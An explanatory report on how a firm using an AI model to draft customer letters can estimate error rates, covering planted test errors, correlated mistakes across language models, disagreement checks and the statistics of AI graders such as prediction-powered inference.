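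*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million of these tests to find out how many it takes to tell good screeners from bad ones. The tests were taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Scores reached a reliability of 0.7 after about 100 tests per screener, meaning 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. This held only if the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than 10% of them on average.

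Buser and colleagues regard a reliability of 0.7 as enough for a first indication, but recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, if a score has consequences for the person. By the formula they use, reaching 0.8 would take about 170 tests, and reaching 0.9 about 390. The letter firm can therefore learn very little about any one employee from its 20 planted errors. It should use them to measure the whole team, not to decide who gets a bonus.

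The researchers also compared the scores with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners' scores on the artificial threats predicted how they did on the real ones. This is good evidence that planted errors can measure the intended skill, though an earlier study had found only a modest correlation in one set of data and none in another.

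Even airports struggle to make their test images realistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate a sample of 600 projected images. The screeners judged that 34% had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying openly in a tray. Screeners could learn to look for these flaws instead of weapons. Reviewers could recognize a planted letter as a test just as easily, for example from an old template or a sentence that doesn't sound like the AI.

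### People miss more when errors are rare

Planted errors can also change how well people search. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that people looking for targets in pictures somewhat like baggage X-rays missed a much larger share of them when they were rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found the same effect when students looked for tools among other objects. Evans and colleagues found it among the radiologists, six of whom later read all 100 test mammograms in a single session.

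| Study | Missed when half the images had a target | Missed when targets were rare |
|---|---|---|
| Wolfe and colleagues | 7% | 30% (1% of images) |
| Fleck and Mitroff | 10% | 31% (2% of images) |
| Evans and colleagues | 12% | 30% (about 1% of images) |

Fifteen of the 50 cancers went unnoticed in normal work, yet all six radiologists found seven of those 15 in the later session. The settings also differed in that the radiologists knew the later session was a study, but one might expect them to have been more careful with what they thought were real patients.

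*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to say they had found one, but their ability to tell a target from a harmless object did not change significantly. Both professionals and novices showed the effect. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which may be a sign of publication bias, so the true effect may be weaker than the average.

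Reviewers miss some errors because they answer too quickly. Fleck and Mitroff let half of their students correct the previous answer, and this group missed only 10% of rare targets. But Chen and Howe cite research in which being able to correct an answer did not help with harder searches. The letter firm could still hold reviewed letters for an hour so that reviewers can take one back if they have second thoughts.

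Reviewers may also be more likely to miss the kinds of errors they rarely see. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an airport-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer used to seeing wrong refund amounts could therefore overlook an unusual mistake, such as a letter that admits legal liability.

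All these experiments involved searching images, often for a few seconds each, which is a different task from checking a letter against a file. If the effect carries over, reviewers will get worse as the AI gets better, and automation bias could add to this. Suppose a new model cuts the firm's error rate from 5% to 1%, or from 100 bad letters a month to 20, and the catch rate falls from 60% to 40%. The firm is still better off, because 12 bad letters now reach customers instead of 40. But the firm's reviewers find eight errors, and if it divides these by the old catch rate, it will estimate 13 errors instead of 20. It needs to measure the catch rate again after any large change in the AI's accuracy.

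### How many errors should the firm plant?

Planting more errors makes the measured catch rate more precise, but it also makes errors more common, which may make reviewers more alert than usual. Adding 20 bad letters to 400 raises the share with an error from 5% to 9.5%, so the firm could overestimate its normal catch rate. Spreading the 20 over a month's 2,000 letters raises the share only to 5.9%, and after five months the firm will have results from 100 planted errors. Airports typically add threats to between 1% and 4% of bags. Evans and colleagues' test cases raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%.

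Planting enough errors takes longer when the AI is seldom wrong. If only 0.5% of the letters contain an error, planting 20 errors a month would triple that share. Planting five a month would raise it only to about 0.75%, but the firm would then need 20 months to plant 100.

A firm might plant errors to keep its reviewers alert. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a letter T among Ls. The students found more of the real Ts, without more false alarms, when the researchers mixed in 50 extra images with a T and pointed it out after each answer. In a second experiment, students searched for both Ts and Os. When all the extra images contained the same letter, the students got no better at finding the other one. If the letter firm plants only wrong amounts, it shouldn't expect its reviewers to notice more omissions.

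Chen and Howe's results were less encouraging. They added enough extra targets that 44% of the images contained one, and compared this with having two people read every image, which took the same amount of work. In their more realistic experiment, the extra targets led people to find more targets but also raise more false alarms, and people were no better at telling targets from harmless shapes. They advised against a clinical trial. A firm that plants hundreds of errors a month could end up with reviewers who flag more but are no better at telling errors from correct work, and its catch rate would no longer describe ordinary work.

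## Does disagreement between AI models reveal errors?

A second employee would need 67 hours to check 400 letters against the customers' files, while a second AI model could probably do it in an hour or two for a few dollars. If the two models give different refund amounts for the same customer, at least one is wrong, and the firm has learned this without an answer key. If they give the same amount, they may both be right or they may have made the same mistake. The more often models share mistakes, the less useful the comparison is.

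### Three ways to compare answers

A firm needs only an ordinary chat window to run each of these checks. Two correct letters can differ in every sentence, so comparing their facts is easier than comparing their wording.

An organization can check for disagreement by asking the same model several times. An employee pastes the customer's file into a new chat each time, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones, and asks for the refund amount and the deadline. If four chats give a refund of $80 and one gives $95, the different answer suggests that the file is confusing. Researchers call the share of answers that match the most common one self-consistency.

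Another way to check the letter is to ask a model from a different maker. The employee gives it the customer's file but not the letter, asks for the same facts, and compares its answers with the letter's in a spreadsheet. The firm could instead show the second model the finished letter and ask whether to accept it. This is quicker, but the model may accept a plausible draft even if it is wrong. Either way, the firm needs permission to share customer files with a second supplier.

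The firm can also ask about a statement and its opposite in separate chats. In one, the employee asks whether it is true that the contract lets this customer cancel in June without a fee. In the other, the employee asks whether it is true that the contract does not let the customer do this. Exactly one of these statements is true, so a model that accepts both has contradicted itself. "The refund is $80" and "the refund is $95" would not work as a pair, because both could be false.

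### How many errors get past both checkers?

Suppose two AI checkers read the month's 100 wrong letters and each accepts 60 of them. The number that both accept could be anything from 20 to 60, depending on how much their errors overlap. Each wrong letter that both accept is a false agreement. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives a formula for how often false agreements happen.

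Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of wrong letters that the first and second checkers accept. For each wrong letter, let E₁ be 1 if the first checker accepts it and 0 if it doesn't, and define E₂ the same way for the second. The averages of E₁ and E₂ are then p₁ and p₂. The product E₁E₂ is 1 only when both checkers accept the letter, so its average is the rate of false agreement, FA.

The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, which here is FA − p₁p₂. Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the correlation, ρ. Since E₁ is always 0 or 1, it equals its own square, so its variance is p₁ − p₁², or p₁(1 − p₁), and its standard deviation is the square root of that. Rearranging gives

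FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) )

With p₁ = p₂ = 0.6, the first term is 0.36 and the square root is 0.24. If the checkers' errors are independent, ρ is 0 and 36 wrong letters get past both. At ρ = 0.4, about 46 do (36 + 9.6). If the checkers make identical errors, ρ is 1 and all 60 get through, because the second checker catches none of the wrong letters the first one missed.

Suppose each checker also flags 10% of the 1,900 correct letters, and these false alarms have a correlation of 0.4 too. The month's letters then divide up as follows, with rounded numbers:

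| Verdict | Wrong letters | Correct letters | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 46 | 1,607 | 2.8% |
| One accepts, one flags | 29 | 205 | 12% |
| Both flag | 26 | 87 | 23% |

Letters on which the checkers disagree are more than twice as likely to be wrong as the average letter. But when the checkers agree to accept a letter, its chance of being wrong falls only from 5% to 2.8%, and acceptance by a single checker would already lower it to 3.4%.

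The firm can measure false agreement by giving both checkers 100 letters with planted mistakes and counting how many both approve. This is easier than testing employees, who may get bored or suspicious if the test is separate from their real work.

### Models often make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On the other, with 349 models and usually nine wrong options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

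More accurate models had more of their remaining errors in common, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Some of this overlap may come from the questions, because good models will all make the same "error" when the answer key is wrong.

The same researchers also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and rated 450 of the pairs themselves. When one model's rating was higher than the human rating, other models' ratings tended to be higher too. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between their errors was about 0.65. Rating résumés is closer to office work than taking an exam is, but the ratings are subjective. If the human rater was unusually strict about a résumé, every model would seem to have made the same mistake.

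Adding more models helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven makers judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The reference standard for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli then calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

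effective number of votes = k ÷ ( 1 + (k − 1)φ )

A panel of k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ is worth k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ) independent votes. The average correlation among the nine judges was 0.391, so they were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be worth only 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and 90.9% of these answers were right, but 29 were wrong. Unanimous answers were more reliable than split ones, where the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. If nine judges of the same accuracy had made their errors independently, more than 99.9% of their unanimous answers would have been right.

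Kohli deliberately included many ambiguous items, on which the majority view of 100 people isn't always the only reasonable answer. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the judges were still worth only 2.7 votes on 179 items where at least 80 of the 100 people agreed, and 2.0 votes on a different test with definite answers.

Newer models' errors are also correlated. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 15 models that were current in June 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average correlation between their errors was 0.46 on a mix of easier tests and 0.38 on a harder one.

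Chen also shows that an average correlation can hide the worst cases. In a larger group of 67 models, all failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). This was about two and a half times as many as a standard statistical model predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. Voting could not have produced the right answer to any of those problems.

### Asking the same model again

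Asking a model the same question several times can reveal mistakes it makes only some of the time, but not a mistake it makes every time, such as misreading a clause the same way in each chat.

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 participants from a graduate computer science course put each question to a model 50 times, using GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions of it. On difficult four-option science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases. In those cases, the agreed answer was wrong 48% of the time. Across all cases, the most common answer was wrong 52% of the time, so answers with high agreement were only slightly less likely to be wrong.

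Agreement was more informative for some other models. When GPT-4.1 mini wrote out its reasoning first, its most common answer was wrong in 42% of all cases but only 28% of those with high agreement. In a follow-up with only 48 questions, the figures were 37% and 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 42% and 36% for the larger Claude Opus 4.7. In both model families, the largest model gave the most consistent answers but wasn't the most accurate, so a firm can't assume that the most consistent model is the most reliable.

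Taking the most common of several answers can also improve the answer, though not for every model. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* gave four models each case of liver, pancreatic or bile duct disease four times and compared their answers with a hospital team's decisions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's first answer matched the team's decision 49% of the time, and its most common answer matched 66% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro's match rate rose from 67% to 75%, GPT-5.2's stayed at 68%, and GPT-4o's fell from 73% to 69%. The most common answer was available for only 97 to 102 of the 107 cases, presumably because the rest had ties, so part of the improvement may come from leaving out difficult cases.

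Litvak also ran the same general-purpose models three times on the psychology papers with planted errors, and the extra runs didn't find any more of the errors.

Ding found repeated answers useful for deciding where to spend effort. Asking only until the answers settled took 60% fewer answers, with no increase in errors. The letter firm could ask three times about every customer and send the cases with mixed answers to an employee, but it should still treat the other cases as unchecked.

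### Does it help to use models from different makers?

Models from different companies make somewhat different mistakes, but Gorbett and colleagues found that this had little effect on how often two models accepted the same false statement. They tested 15 openly available models from five families on statements that were either true or false. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

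These figures come from probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. With a different type of probe, false agreement was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). A firm that compares written answers may get a different result.

The gain is small partly because lowering the correlation changes only the second term of the formula. Two checkers that each accept many wrong letters will still accept many of the same ones by chance. If the letter firm lowers the correlation between its two checkers from 0.4 to 0.3, the number of wrong letters that pass both falls from 46 to 43. Replacing one checker with one that accepts only 30 of the wrong letters, while keeping the correlation at 0.4, reduces the number to 27.

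The maker's name is also a poor guide to which models will make the same mistakes. In Kohli's panel, errors were only slightly more correlated between models from the same maker than between models from different makers. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different makers and had a correlation of 0.60. In Gorbett and colleagues' study, false agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29%, depending on the pair and the set of statements. The letter firm would learn more by testing two or three possible pairs on its own planted errors than by choosing models from different makers.

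### What a contradiction can prove

A model that accepts both a statement and its opposite must be wrong about one of them, even if nobody at the firm knows which. If two models both accept the same pair, they have agreed on a false statement. Gorbett and colleagues use this to calculate a minimum rate of false agreement without an answer key.

Suppose the letter firm gives two models 100 pairs of opposite statements about its contracts. On ten pairs, both models accept the false statement. On six of those ten, both also accept the true one. The firm can see that both models accepted two opposite statements in these six pairs, so it knows they agree on a false statement in at least 6% of pairs. In the other four, at least one model rejects the true statement, so the firm can't tell whether the statement they agree on is true.

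The check therefore gives a minimum but no useful maximum. In the study's tests on written answers, contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of false agreements, depending on the set of statements, after correcting for the models' tendency to say yes. The uncorrected figures, 71% to 98%, were higher mainly because a model that says yes to almost everything contradicts itself constantly.

Contradictions reveal fewer errors as models become more consistent. A model that never contradicts itself can still be wrong every time, and the check will then give a minimum of zero errors. The firm also has to write each pair of opposites so that the two statements can't both be true. If both are true, for example because the contract allows free cancellation only for some services, accepting both isn't a mistake.

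### Evidence that disagreement finds errors

Several studies show that comparing models can help find errors. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, March 2026) measured how low a probability one model assigned to the words in another model's answer. On a broad set of exam questions, this measure separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for a score based on the answering model's own uncertainty and 0.5 for guessing. A second model can help catch confident mistakes because it may not share the answering model's confidence.

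Measuring surprise requires word probabilities that many commercial services don't provide. Checking whether the second model gives the same answer to the question doesn't require them, and it worked at least as well. Its AUC was 0.76 on the exam questions, 0.78 and 0.79 on two versions of a trivia test, and 0.90 on school mathematics. For a check that can only flag or pass an answer, the AUC is the average of the share of wrong answers it flags and the share of correct answers it passes. An AUC of 0.90 could mean that the check flags 90% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones.

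All seven models in the study were small, with at most eight billion parameters. The simple comparison used pairs in which the second model was clearly more accurate than the first. When two models were almost equally accurate on one trivia test, the surprise score did worse than guessing (0.42). Gorbett and Jana suggest that the signal fades when both models lack the same knowledge.

*Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini* (Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models on a task that resembles office work. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each extracted 384 pieces of information from eight papers on knee surgery, such as the number of patients and the type of graft. Each model took about half an hour, and the total cost was $3.22. Both models were fully correct on 315 items, only one model was fully correct on 24, and neither was fully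 correct on 45.

Comparing the answers would have pointed a human reviewer to the 24 items that only one model got right. It would have been less reliable for the other 45. In 28 of these, both answers were only partly correct, mostly because they left out details, and two incomplete answers can appear to agree.

The choice of models matters too. In *A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE*, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 pro agreed on 257 of 321 medical exam questions and were right on 94.9% of those. This was not significantly better than DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on the whole exam, so agreement from o1 pro, the weaker model, added little assurance that DeepSeek-R1's answer was correct.

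### Pooling flags and taking votes

Litvak's benchmark of 100 planted errors seems to contradict the finding that nine judges are only as useful as two. GPT-5.5, the best single system, caught 71 of the errors, and the worst caught 30. All the general-purpose models together caught 91, and adding two commercial review tools raised the total to 93.

The difference is in how the researchers combined the answers. Kohli's judges voted, so one judge who was right could lose to eight who were wrong. Litvak counted an error as caught if any system noticed it. Suppose the letter firm has three AI checkers, each with a catch rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, and that their verdicts are independent:

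| When the firm flags a letter | Wrong letters flagged, of 100 | Correct letters flagged, of 1,900 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker flags it | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| Any of the three flags it | 78 | 515 | 13% |
| At least two of the three flag it | 35 | 53 | 40% |

Pooling the checkers' flags nearly doubles the number of errors caught, while a majority vote catches fewer errors than a single checker would. Pooling would help less if the checkers tended to miss the same errors. Adding a checker to the pool can never lower the number of errors caught, but it can add false alarms, so pooling is most useful when an employee can confirm or reject each flag quickly, for example by looking up a refund in the billing system.

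Litvak didn't measure false alarms. The eleven systems in the published ranking made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, or about 364 per paper before removing duplicates. GPT-5.5 alone made 512 in the run that caught 71 errors. At five minutes per comment, an employee would need 303 hours to check them all, or 43 hours to check only GPT-5.5's. Some of the extra comments probably describe real faults in the original papers, and many will be duplicates, but nobody knows how many are wrong.

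The 93 therefore measures how many errors the systems could find between them, not how well the method would work in an office. Litvak observes that the more successful systems tended to make more comments. An AI model also decided which comments matched a planted error, and Litvak checked only some of its decisions.

The firm should count false alarms before it adopts a pool of checkers. It could have an employee check 50 randomly chosen flags. If 40 are false alarms, about 80% of the time spent on flags goes to letters that were already correct. The firm may then do better using only the two checkers that add the most confirmed errors to the total found.

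### When all the models get the same incomplete file

Models can share an error because of what the organization gives them. In the clearest example, from November 2026, Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, used four openly available models (Qwen 3.6, Nemotron 3 Super and two versions of Gemma 4) to search 15,600 annual reports by US companies for a particular kind of loan condition, such as a limit on debt relative to earnings.

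All four models gave the same answer for about 89% of the reports. To check their accuracy, Gun had two stronger models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, read 420 of the reports in full, and settled the cases where these two disagreed. When all four models had found a condition, it was present in 138 of 140 sampled reports. But when all four had found none, an estimated 5% of the reports contained one (95% interval 2.5% to 9.2%). All four models missed the condition in about one in eight of the reports that contained one.

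Gun traced all 16 missed conditions in the sample to rules that the models shared. In five cases, the software that picked out passages for the models left out the relevant one. In eight, the instructions didn't ask for that type of condition. In two, the level was a formula, and the system counted only numbers. In the last case, all four models found the right sentence, but an automatic check rejected the quotation because it ran across a page break.

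Four better models would have missed most of these conditions too. The letter firm would have the same problem if it gave every model a summary of the contract that left out the cancellation terms. It could avoid this by giving the second model the full contract and writing its instructions from scratch.

Disagreement worked well as a warning in Gun's study. Of 60 sampled reports on which the models disagreed, 48 contained a condition that at least one model had missed. However, the reference standard also came mostly from AI models, which may share mistakes. In a small check, Gun disagreed with those models on 2 of 30 clauses and was undecided on another 4.

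*The record is part of the task* (2026) offers some support for comparing different evidence. In the study, software that classifies safety reports read two separate accounts of the same event, and cases where the two readings disagreed went to review. This found more errors than reviewing the same number of cases where the software had low confidence, whether reviewers checked 1% or 30% of cases. The analysis was exploratory, so it doesn't show how many errors the method would find in everyday use. The letter firm could try something similar by asking one model to work out a refund from the billing record and another to work it out from the customer's emails.

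### From multiple-choice tests to office letters

Multiple-choice questions can exaggerate how much models agree. If a question has three wrong options, two models that guess independently will pick the same one a third of the time when both are wrong. Some agreement may also come from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options in 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini chose the same answer in every order for only 35% of them. Two models that invent a refund amount independently are much less likely to choose the same number. If both write $95 when the customer is owed $80, the errors probably share a cause, such as an old price list.

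Models don't necessarily fail together less often in open-ended work. Chen gave a group of models difficult science questions without answer options, and every model was wrong on 12.7% of them, a higher share than in the multiple-choice version. When many models choose among four options, at least one will usually pick the right answer by luck. Asking a model to accept or reject a letter resembles a multiple-choice question with two options, so two models can easily give the same wrong verdict for different reasons.

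Exam questions are also much harder for models than most letters. When a model gets half of all questions wrong, even a useful signal misses many errors, so Ding's figure of 48% can't be used to estimate how often a refund amount that models agree on would be wrong. Gun's estimate of 5% is more relevant, but it applies to a single task in which the models had to find a condition in a long report, not write a letter.

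Many of the models tested are out of date. Kim and colleagues studied models from 2025 or earlier, and Ding's main experiment used GPT-4.1, which lacks the built-in reasoning of current models. But reasoning might not make errors more independent. When Kohli told the judges to reason step by step, the effective number of votes fell from 2.2 to 1.9. Results from Chen and Gun on 2026 models suggest that shared errors remain common, but none of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026 on ordinary business letters.

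Better models could share more of their errors and still be better checkers. If two new checkers each accept only 20 of the 100 wrong letters, and the correlation between their errors is 0.6 instead of 0.4, the formula gives 4 + 9.6, or about 14 wrong letters that pass both, compared with 46 for the old pair.

### What to do when models agree or disagree

Disagreement between two models is a good reason to check the customer's file, but it doesn't show which model is right. If an employee can look up the answer in a minute, that is better than asking a third model to break the tie. Debate, in which the models argue for their answers, is a separate method with its own evidence.

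Agreement between AI models is weak evidence that an output is correct. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026), an audit of what German health insurers publish online, used two models and queued cases for human review when they disagreed. In the audit, agreement "cannot close a case", because both models may rely on the same incomplete source. Medical and legal questions went to specialists regardless of what the models concluded.

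At the letter firm, an employee could check every letter on which the models disagree about an amount or a deadline, plus a random sample of 100 letters on which they agree. If three of the 100 are wrong, the firm can estimate that about 3% of the letters on which the models agree contain errors, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 8%. The rate of disagreement can't replace this sample, because it would fall if both models started using the same outdated price list, even though the letters would be getting worse.

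## When does an AI grader save human checking?

An AI grader is a language model that marks another model's output against written instructions. The letter firm could give the grader all 2,000 drafts, each with the customer's file, and have it accept or flag each one. This would cost far less than 333 hours of employee time. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluation systems either treat such verdicts as the truth or correct them only roughly. The firm would do better to assume the grader makes mistakes and measure how often it does.

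### A grader can be 95% accurate and miss most errors

Suppose the grader accepts 98% of the correct letters and 60% of the wrong ones:

| | Wrong letters | Correct letters | All letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 60 | 1,862 | 1,922 |
| Flagged | 40 | 38 | 78 |

The grader is right about 1,902 of the 2,000 letters, or 95%, but it catches only 40 of the 100 wrong ones. A program that accepted every letter without reading it would also be right 95% of the time.

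Published agreement rates can mislead in the same way. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 AI graders with people who had chosen the better of two chatbot answers. An agreement rate of 85% corresponded to a kappa of only about 0.48. Ties, which the agreement rate leaves out, probably explain part of this gap. If each side won half the time, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70.

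The graders' ranking also depended on the test. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on the chatbot answers and twentieth on a set of questions with objectively right answers. The firm therefore can't pick a grader from a published ranking and has to test graders on its own letters.

### Correcting the grader's count

The grader flags 78 letters, which suggests an error rate of 3.9% instead of 5%. The firm can correct this estimate if it knows how often the grader is wrong. Let θ be the share of letters that are correct and q the share that the grader accepts. Let s be the share of correct letters it accepts and α the share of wrong letters it accepts. The catch rate is 1 − α, and the false-alarm rate is 1 − s.

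Every accepted letter is either a correct one or a wrong one that the grader missed, so

q = sθ + α(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (q − α) ÷ (s − α)

For the letters, this is (0.961 − 0.60) ÷ (0.98 − 0.60) = 0.95, an error rate of 5%. Medical statisticians call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

The estimated error rate is very sensitive to s, the share of correct letters that the grader accepts. If the firm believed s was 97% instead of 98%, it would estimate an error rate of 2.4%, and if it believed s was 99%, it would estimate 7.4%. To estimate s to within one percentage point, someone would have to check about 750 correct letters.

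### How many letters do people have to check first?

To find s and α, people have to mark some letters right or wrong. Each such verdict is called a human label. The firm could spend the same labels on an ordinary random audit, so the grader saves work only if calibrating it takes fewer. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give a formula for comparing the two:

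label efficiency = θ(1 − θ)(s − α)² ÷ [ θ√( s(1 − s) ) + (1 − θ)√( α(1 − α) ) ]²

The label efficiency is the number of labels a direct audit needs divided by the number that calibrating the grader needs for the same precision. The grader saves labels when this value is above 1. For the letters, the numerator is 0.0475 × 0.1444 = 0.00686 and the denominator is 0.0248, so the label efficiency is 0.28. Calibrating the grader therefore takes about 3.6 times as many labels as auditing the letters directly.

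To match an audit of 100 letters, the firm would need about 362 labels, ideally 306 on correct letters and 56 on wrong ones. Because nobody knows in advance which letters are wrong, a reviewer would have to read about 1,100 random letters to find 56 wrong ones at an error rate of 5%. Reading that many would already give the firm a far more precise audit than the 100-letter one. Choi and colleagues don't count this extra reading in their comparison. The firm could instead calibrate the grader on planted errors, provided they are as hard to spot as the real ones.

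The researchers applied the formula to two multiple-choice tests with answer keys, one with 8,000 text questions and one with 1,000 questions that include images. On each test, eight models marked one another's answers, which gave 56 pairs of grader and graded model. The grader saw the question, the options and the other model's choice, and judged whether that choice was correct. The researchers collected about 470,000 verdicts in total, from which they could calculate s and α for each pair.

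Only 6 of the 56 pairs of grader and graded model saved labels on the text questions, and none did on the questions with images. The best result, a label efficiency of 1.45, came from GPT-5.5 grading Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model. When Claude Sonnet 5 graded GPT-5.5, its verdicts were right 84% of the time, but calibrating the grader would have taken four times as many labels as a direct audit. GPT-5.5 answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so accepting every answer would have been nearly as accurate.

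The price of the AI's verdicts matters less in an office. For each of the six pairs that saved labels, the grader became cheaper overall once the cost of a human label passed a threshold, which ranged from $0.09 to $21.55. A ten-minute check by an employee who costs $30 an hour comes to $5, which is above the threshold for five of the six pairs.

These results show that the correction formula rarely saves labels. AI graders may still be useful for measurement, because there is a more efficient way to combine their verdicts with human ones.

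### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference starts from the grader's average and uses a random sample to find out how far off it is. At the letter firm, it would work like this:

1. The AI grader marks all 2,000 letters.
2. A reviewer checks 200 random letters without seeing the AI's verdicts.
3. The firm subtracts the grader's flag rate for those 200 letters from the reviewer's error rate.
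4. It adds the difference to the grader's flag rate for the other 1,800 letters.

Suppose the reviewer draws an unlucky sample and finds 14 wrong letters, or 7%. The grader flags ten of the same 200 letters (5%) but only 68 of the other 1,800 (3.8%). The estimate is 3.8% + (7% − 5%) = 5.8%, closer to the true 5% than the reviewer's 7%. The method helps here because the grader flags a larger share of the sample than of the other letters, which shows that the sample is more suspicious than the rest.

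False alarms can also make the estimate worse. In another sample, the reviewer might find ten wrong letters, exactly 5%, while the grader flags twelve (6%) because of extra false alarms. That leaves 66 flags among the other 1,800 letters (3.7%), and the estimate would be 3.7% + (5% − 6%) = 2.7%.

A tuned version makes only part of the adjustment:

estimate = reviewer's error rate + λ × (flag rate for unchecked letters − flag rate for checked letters)

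Setting λ = 1 gives the plain method, and setting λ = 0 leaves the grader out. The best value depends on how closely the grader's verdicts follow the truth, and for this grader it is about 0.43. With that value, the two samples would give estimates of 6.5% and 4.0%. The plain method comes closer to 5% in the first sample, but the tuned method has a smaller error on average.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples the plain method is always at least as precise as the correction formula, and that the tuned version is the most precise of the three. Their formulas and the one from Choi and colleagues give these figures for the letter firm's grader, if the firm has so many AI verdicts that chance variation in them hardly matters:

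| Method | Human labels needed to match an audit of 100 letters |
|---|---|
| Random audit without the grader | 100 |
| Correction formula, ideal mix of right and wrong letters | 362 |
| Correction formula, random sample | 446 |
| Prediction-powered inference, plain | 103 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 82 |

The same grader can therefore more than quadruple the work or reduce it by 18%, depending on the arithmetic.

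Even the tuned method may not save any human checking if the grader is poor. AI graders are not very good at predicting which of two chatbot answers people will prefer. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 agreed with people only 68% of the time. Chen and colleagues tried all three methods on similar data with 41 to 49 human labels. The correction formula gave 90% intervals 76 to 96 percentage points wide, and the tuned method gave intervals of 27 to 30 points. But the human labels alone would have given an interval of about 24 to 26 points by the textbook formula. Choi and colleagues cite research showing that estimating λ with few labels adds uncertainty.

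### How much can a grader save at best?

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a grader no better at its task than the model it grades can at most halve the number of human labels needed. The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the truth. However many AI verdicts a firm adds, they can make a set of human labels at most 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²) times as informative. If the grader's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the graded model's outputs are, ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so the factor can't exceed 2.

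The number of mistakes a grader makes limits its factor, and the kind of mistakes determines how close it gets to that limit. For example, a grader that catches all 100 wrong letters but also flags 100 correct ones makes 100 mistakes, as many as the AI that wrote the letters, and its factor is 1.9. The grader in the main example makes 98 mistakes, but its factor is only 1.22 because most of them are missed errors.

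The proof assumes that people check a simple random sample, that each output is either right or wrong, and that the method gives the right answer on average. Savings can be larger when the grader is better than the graded model or when checking is easier than doing the work. A grader that makes half as many mistakes as the model could cut the number of labels needed to a quarter. If the letter firm found a grader that accepted 99% of correct letters and only 10% of wrong ones, it would need about 27 labels instead of 100.

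Dorner and colleagues found smaller savings in practice. On a multiple-choice test, AI graders saved less than half of the human checking, except when the best models of 2024 graded a much weaker one. On chatbot answers, they always saved less than half. The models are old, but the proof doesn't depend on their age. A firm that uses the best available model to write its letters will have trouble finding a much better one to grade them.

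### Using the AI's own confidence

The AI that writes the letters can also help with the audit by giving a confidence score for each one. Choi and colleagues had models estimate the probability, from 1 to 100, that each answer was correct, and these figures were often far too high. On the questions with images, all eight models were overconfident, one by almost 60 percentage points.

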